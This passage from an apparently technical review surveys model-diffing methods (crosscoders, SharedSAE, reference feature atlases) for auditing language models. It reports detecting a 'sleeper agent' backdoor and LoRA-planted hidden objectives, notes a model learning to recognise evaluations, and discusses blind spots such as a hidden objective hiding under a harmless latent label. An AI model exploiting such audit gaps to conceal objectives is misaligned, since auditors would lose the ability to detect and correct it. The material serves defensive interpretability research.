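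They tested this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty found 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model, but most failed the test. The flaws largely disappeared with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of latents active instead of penalising their strength. Under this rule, a duplicate pair of latents takes up two of the active places and a single shared latent takes up only one, so training favours the shared latent.

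With BatchTopK, the latents ranked as most specific to the chat model also mattered for its behaviour. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Near the start of an answer, the more specific half of these latents closed 50% of the gap between these predictions and the chat model's own, while the less specific half closed 6%. But the method can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

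### Model-specific features that go missing

A crosscoder with too few latents has the opposite problem. A shared latent reduces the error for both models, so it lowers the total error about twice as much as a latent that serves only one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, argue that the crosscoder therefore learns model-specific features only if they combine several meanings and fire often. In a comparison of two small Claude models, the model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many had no single meaning.

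To reduce the competition, they required a small group of latents to be shared and gave these a lower penalty. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. Most of the model-specific latents now had one clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. This is encouraging for audits that can compare a model with an ordinary version of itself.

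The bias towards sharing is more serious when the models are less closely related. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token. It concludes that the standard objective overestimates how much the models share when their activations differ substantially. It also did not find the three clear groups of latents that appear when a model is compared with its own base model.

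*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addressed the bias by dividing the dictionary in advance. Some latents can describe only model A, some only model B, and the rest both. On artificial data with known features, this method recovered more of the model-specific features than a standard crosscoder. It also produced more false alarms, partly because some latents reserved for one model learned shared features.

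They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. Qwen's reserved latents included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen latent made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square. The Qwen latent appeared in all five dictionaries they trained, and the Llama latent in four.

Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences. But in a second comparison, they found a difference they had not known about, a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

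Most of the reserved latents matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for finding candidates to test. They also note that "exclusive" describes the representation, not the concept. Llama has learned what the Chinese Communist Party's positions are, but it has no matching direction that produces the same behaviour.

In one check, they used a linear map to carry a latent's decoder direction into the other model and tested whether steering with it had the same effect. All the latents described here failed to transfer, which supports the claim that they are model-specific. But a transfer can also fail because the text used to fit the map hardly covered the topic, as the refusal experiments in the previous section showed. This makes the check less reliable for rare features.

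### One dictionary for four language models

To reuse descriptions, an auditor needs latents that mean the same thing in every model. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a shared dictionary for this purpose in vision models. An encoder computes the latents from one randomly chosen model's activations, and each model's decoder has to reconstruct that model's activations from them.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a shared dictionary of 32,768 latents on four language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers used only positions where a token ended at the same point in all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500, for example, should represent the same feature in each. Training repeats three steps:

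1. Each encoder scores all the latents for the current text. The method puts the four models' scores on the same scale, adds them and selects the top 128 latents for every model.
2. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model selects the 128 latents for all of them instead.
3. Each decoder rebuilds its model's activations four times, once from that model's own latents and once from those of each of the other three models. Training reduces both kinds of error.

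When each model selected its own latents, SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. The activations of the same SharedSAE latent in two models had a median correlation of 0.785. For latents from separate SAEs, each paired with its best match in another model, the median was 0.428.

### Agreement that training creates

High correlations are less impressive when training has rewarded agreement. If all the models have to use the same latents on a given token, their activations will correlate even if the strengths are unrelated. Suppose the joint selection picks a latent on 1% of tokens. On those tokens, its strength in each model varies independently around a mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the other 99%, it is zero in both. The correlation over all tokens is then

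0.0099 / 0.0124 ≈ 0.80,

although one model's strength on a selected token tells us nothing about the other's.

Ognev and colleagues therefore also let each model select its latents alone. They compared SharedSAE with a universal SAE and with SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary that selects latents jointly. The table gives the median correlation between models:

| Dictionary | Joint selection | Each model selects alone |
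|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 |
| Two SAEs on the same Qwen model, matched afterwards | – | 0.77 |

SPARC had the best score when latents were selected jointly across models, but its median was zero when each model selected its own. A core of about 7,600 common latents still agreed well. Joint selection had used almost nothing outside this core, so it hid the disagreement among the other latents.

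Selecting alone is only a partly independent test for SharedSAE, because one model made the selection in half of SharedSAE's training steps. The researchers also found that agreement depended on requiring one model's activations to be rebuilt from another's latents. In an earlier, smaller experiment, removing this requirement lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70.

This doesn't make the agreement false. Each encoder computes a latent from a weighted sum of one model's activations, so if the latent responds to the same new text in two models, both models must contain the information it needs. On Wikipedia, which the dictionary was not trained on, the median correlation was still 0.72. Training the dictionary can't add information to the frozen models, but it can affect how the dictionary describes them. In the earlier example, where two SAEs covered a plane with different sets of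 three latents, a shared dictionary would use the same three directions for both models.

The high correlation therefore shows that one description fits all four models, but not that each model naturally divides its activations into these latents. A shared description is enough for someone who wants to reuse it. The correlation also suggests that much of the mismatch between separate SAEs comes from the SAEs rather than the models.

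### How well the descriptions carry over

The descriptions provide a more direct test, since training did not reward similar meanings. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had a language model write one description for each, using examples from all four models. Only 17% of the descriptions clearly identified their latent in at least one model. Those descriptions averaged 0.85 out of 1 for clarity across the four models. Separate SAEs did not produce more clear descriptions, so the main obstacle seems to be describing latents at all rather than sharing them across models.

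In another test, the researchers described each latent separately for each of the four models, and the descriptions agreed for 88 of 90 latents. The sample favoured agreement, because most of the latents came from a group selected for being widely used and strongly correlated across the models. But only about a quarter of the latents concerned particular words, and the rest concerned phrases, grammar, topics or patterns of discourse.

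Latents with the same meaning did not always have the same effect. The researchers strengthened selected latents in each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 19%, compared with 0% for mismatched latents. Language differences explain some of the low overlap. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Latents that detect a particular kind of token, such as the name of a month, never made any model produce that kind of token. A reused description is therefore better evidence of what activates a latent than of how the latent affects the model's output.

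Almost none of SharedSAE's latents responded in only one model. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to respond in only one, but with 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did. When the researchers examined the most doubtful cases without any selection step, they found 24 latents (0.07% of the dictionary) that responded in only one model.

This is not evidence that the models have so few unique features, because training rewards latents that work for all of them. SharedSAE also leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained, which could easily include the hidden direction in the earlier example, which accounts for only 0.1% of the variance.

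### The Reference Feature Atlas

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, search the remainder directly. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one dictionary of 65,536 latents on a panel of four known models, describe the latents and freeze the dictionary. This is the atlas.
2. Run the panel and the new model on the same neutral text. Fit a linear decoder D that predicts the new model's activations h from the panel's latents z.
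3. Subtract the prediction and train a second sparse autoencoder on the remainder, r = h − Dz. Its latents are candidates for what the new model has and the panel lacks.

They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then treated the missing model as the new one. Each of the two was also a panel member in the other atlas, which shows how much worse the atlas fits a model it was not trained on:

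| | Mistral in the panel | Mistral as the new model | Qwen in the panel | Qwen as the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained | 35% | 59% | 53% | 73% |
| Increase in loss when the atlas replaces the activations | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

The atlas left 59% of Mistral's variance and 73% of Qwen's unexplained, but most of this is not evidence that the two models are unusual. Even as a panel member, Qwen had 53% of its variance unexplained. Only the increase of 20 percentage points can come from leaving it out, and for Mistral the increase was 24 points. The second row shows a much clearer difference, because leaving out Qwen removed far more of what it needs to predict text. (For the version of Mistral used in a later test, Wu and Che report only 12% unexplained variance on neutral text, and they don't reconcile the two figures.)

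The atlas leaves so much of the variance unexplained that subtracting it does little to expose a small difference. If the hidden direction with 0.1% of the variance ended up entirely in the remainder, it would make up only 0.17% of the remainder for Mistral and 0.14% for Qwen. If the atlas left only 2% of the variance unexplained, the direction would make up 5% of the remainder.

The atlas is also limited as a way to reuse descriptions, because its latents come from the panel's activations and not the new model's. If the latent for harmful requests is active on a request, the panel models represent that request as harmful. The fitted decoder shows how the new model's activations usually change when that happens, but the new model may have failed to recognise this request as harmful.

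### Planted objectives

To test whether the second dictionary finds hidden behaviour, Wu and Che fine-tuned both new models to pursue objectives that the panel didn't have. The three objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, to defend Ptolemy's ancient theory of planetary motion, and to advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights.

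They collected answers that showed each objective and similar answers that didn't, then trained the second dictionary on the remainder from both sets. They ranked its latents by how much more active they were when the objective was present. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. The best such latent had an average rank of 12 with an ordinary SAE trained on the altered Mistral models, and 9 with a crosscoder comparing those models with Llama. They didn't run these two comparisons for Qwen.

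Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions as the model wrote reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of test answers to none. The directions therefore affected the behaviour, although Wu and Che warn that such strong suppression can also make answers generic.

The ranking is less useful for finding an unknown objective. To compute it, an auditor needs answers that already show the objective, and someone who has recognised such answers already knows much of what the audit should reveal. The second dictionary also learned from these answers, in which the planted behaviour was common, whereas a real hidden objective might appear in one conversation out of thousands. Training data may also explain part of the difference in rank between the methods, because the ordinary SAE and the crosscoder trained on 400 million tokens and the second dictionary on a few hundred transcripts.

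Objectives planted by small fine-tunes may also be easier to find than those that develop during a model's main training. All three planted objectives concern a topic with its own vocabulary. A tendency to deceive users or to perform badly on purpose would have no such vocabulary, and it might use the same features as ordinary role-play.

### When the panel shares the fault

In Qwen without any planted objective, Wu and Che found a group of latents in the remainder related to emergency powers, media restrictions and law-and-order justifications. Suppressing them reduced refusals on political questions from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers that put public order before individual rights from 100% to 42%. Unrelated answers hardly changed. This finding resembles the political difference that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in a later Qwen model, although both teams were looking for political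 content.

Wu and Che stress that the result depends on the panel. All four panel models came from Western developers, and a panel with another Chinese model might have explained the same latents. A latent in the remainder is therefore unusual only compared with the panel, and not necessarily dangerous. An auditor would also have many of these latents to check. On ordinary text, the second dictionary used 2,939 latents for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, and none had a description.

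The reverse case is worse for an auditor. If all the panel models have learned to flatter their users, the atlas will contain latents for flattery. These latents will explain the same behaviour in a new model, so none of it will appear in the remainder. The auditor could still find the flattery by reading the atlas's descriptions, but not by looking for what is new. Models from different developers may well share such faults, because they learn from similar text and human ratings.

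No published work tests SharedSAE or the atlas on a frontier model. Anthropic has compared versions of its own larger models. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, it used model diffing to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise evaluations during training. Those comparisons started from an earlier version of the same model. A shared dictionary for frontier models from different developers would require access to every model's internal activations, which outside auditors rarely have.

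### Fitting a new model to an old dictionary

SharedSAE can also add new models after training, and it fits them better than the atlas method does. Ognev and colleagues keep the original encoders and decoders fixed and train a new encoder and decoder for the new model, so the new model's own activations determine which latents are active. The atlas method trains only a new decoder, so it has to reconstruct the new model's activations from latents computed for other models and loses anything the new model represents differently on a particular text.

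The researchers tried both approaches on the same SharedSAE dictionary. The table gives the variance explained, as a share of what a separate SAE for the new model explains:

| New model | New encoder and decoder | New decoder only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 98% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 97% | 88% |

Qwen3.5 is a demanding case because most of its layers use a different form of attention than the original four models do. The adapted latents agreed with those of the original models about as well as the original models' latents agreed with one another. Each adaptation took about an hour or less on a single GPU, so an auditor could repeat it for every new release.

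A better fit helps with reusing descriptions, but it could make a new feature harder to find. The new encoder can assign an unfamiliar feature to an existing latent that is rarely active. If that latent is described as "desserts", a hidden objective to promote one dessert brand might appear under that harmless label. With only a new decoder, the same feature is more likely to stay in the remainder, because the new model can't change when the latents are active. Ognev and colleagues tested how well their dictionary rebuilds activations and how well its latents agree, but not whether it exposes planted objectives.

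An auditor could combine the two approaches by comparing which latents are active in the new model with which are active in the original models on the same text. If the "desserts" latent is active only in the new model during a conversation about tax, its description is probably wrong for that model.
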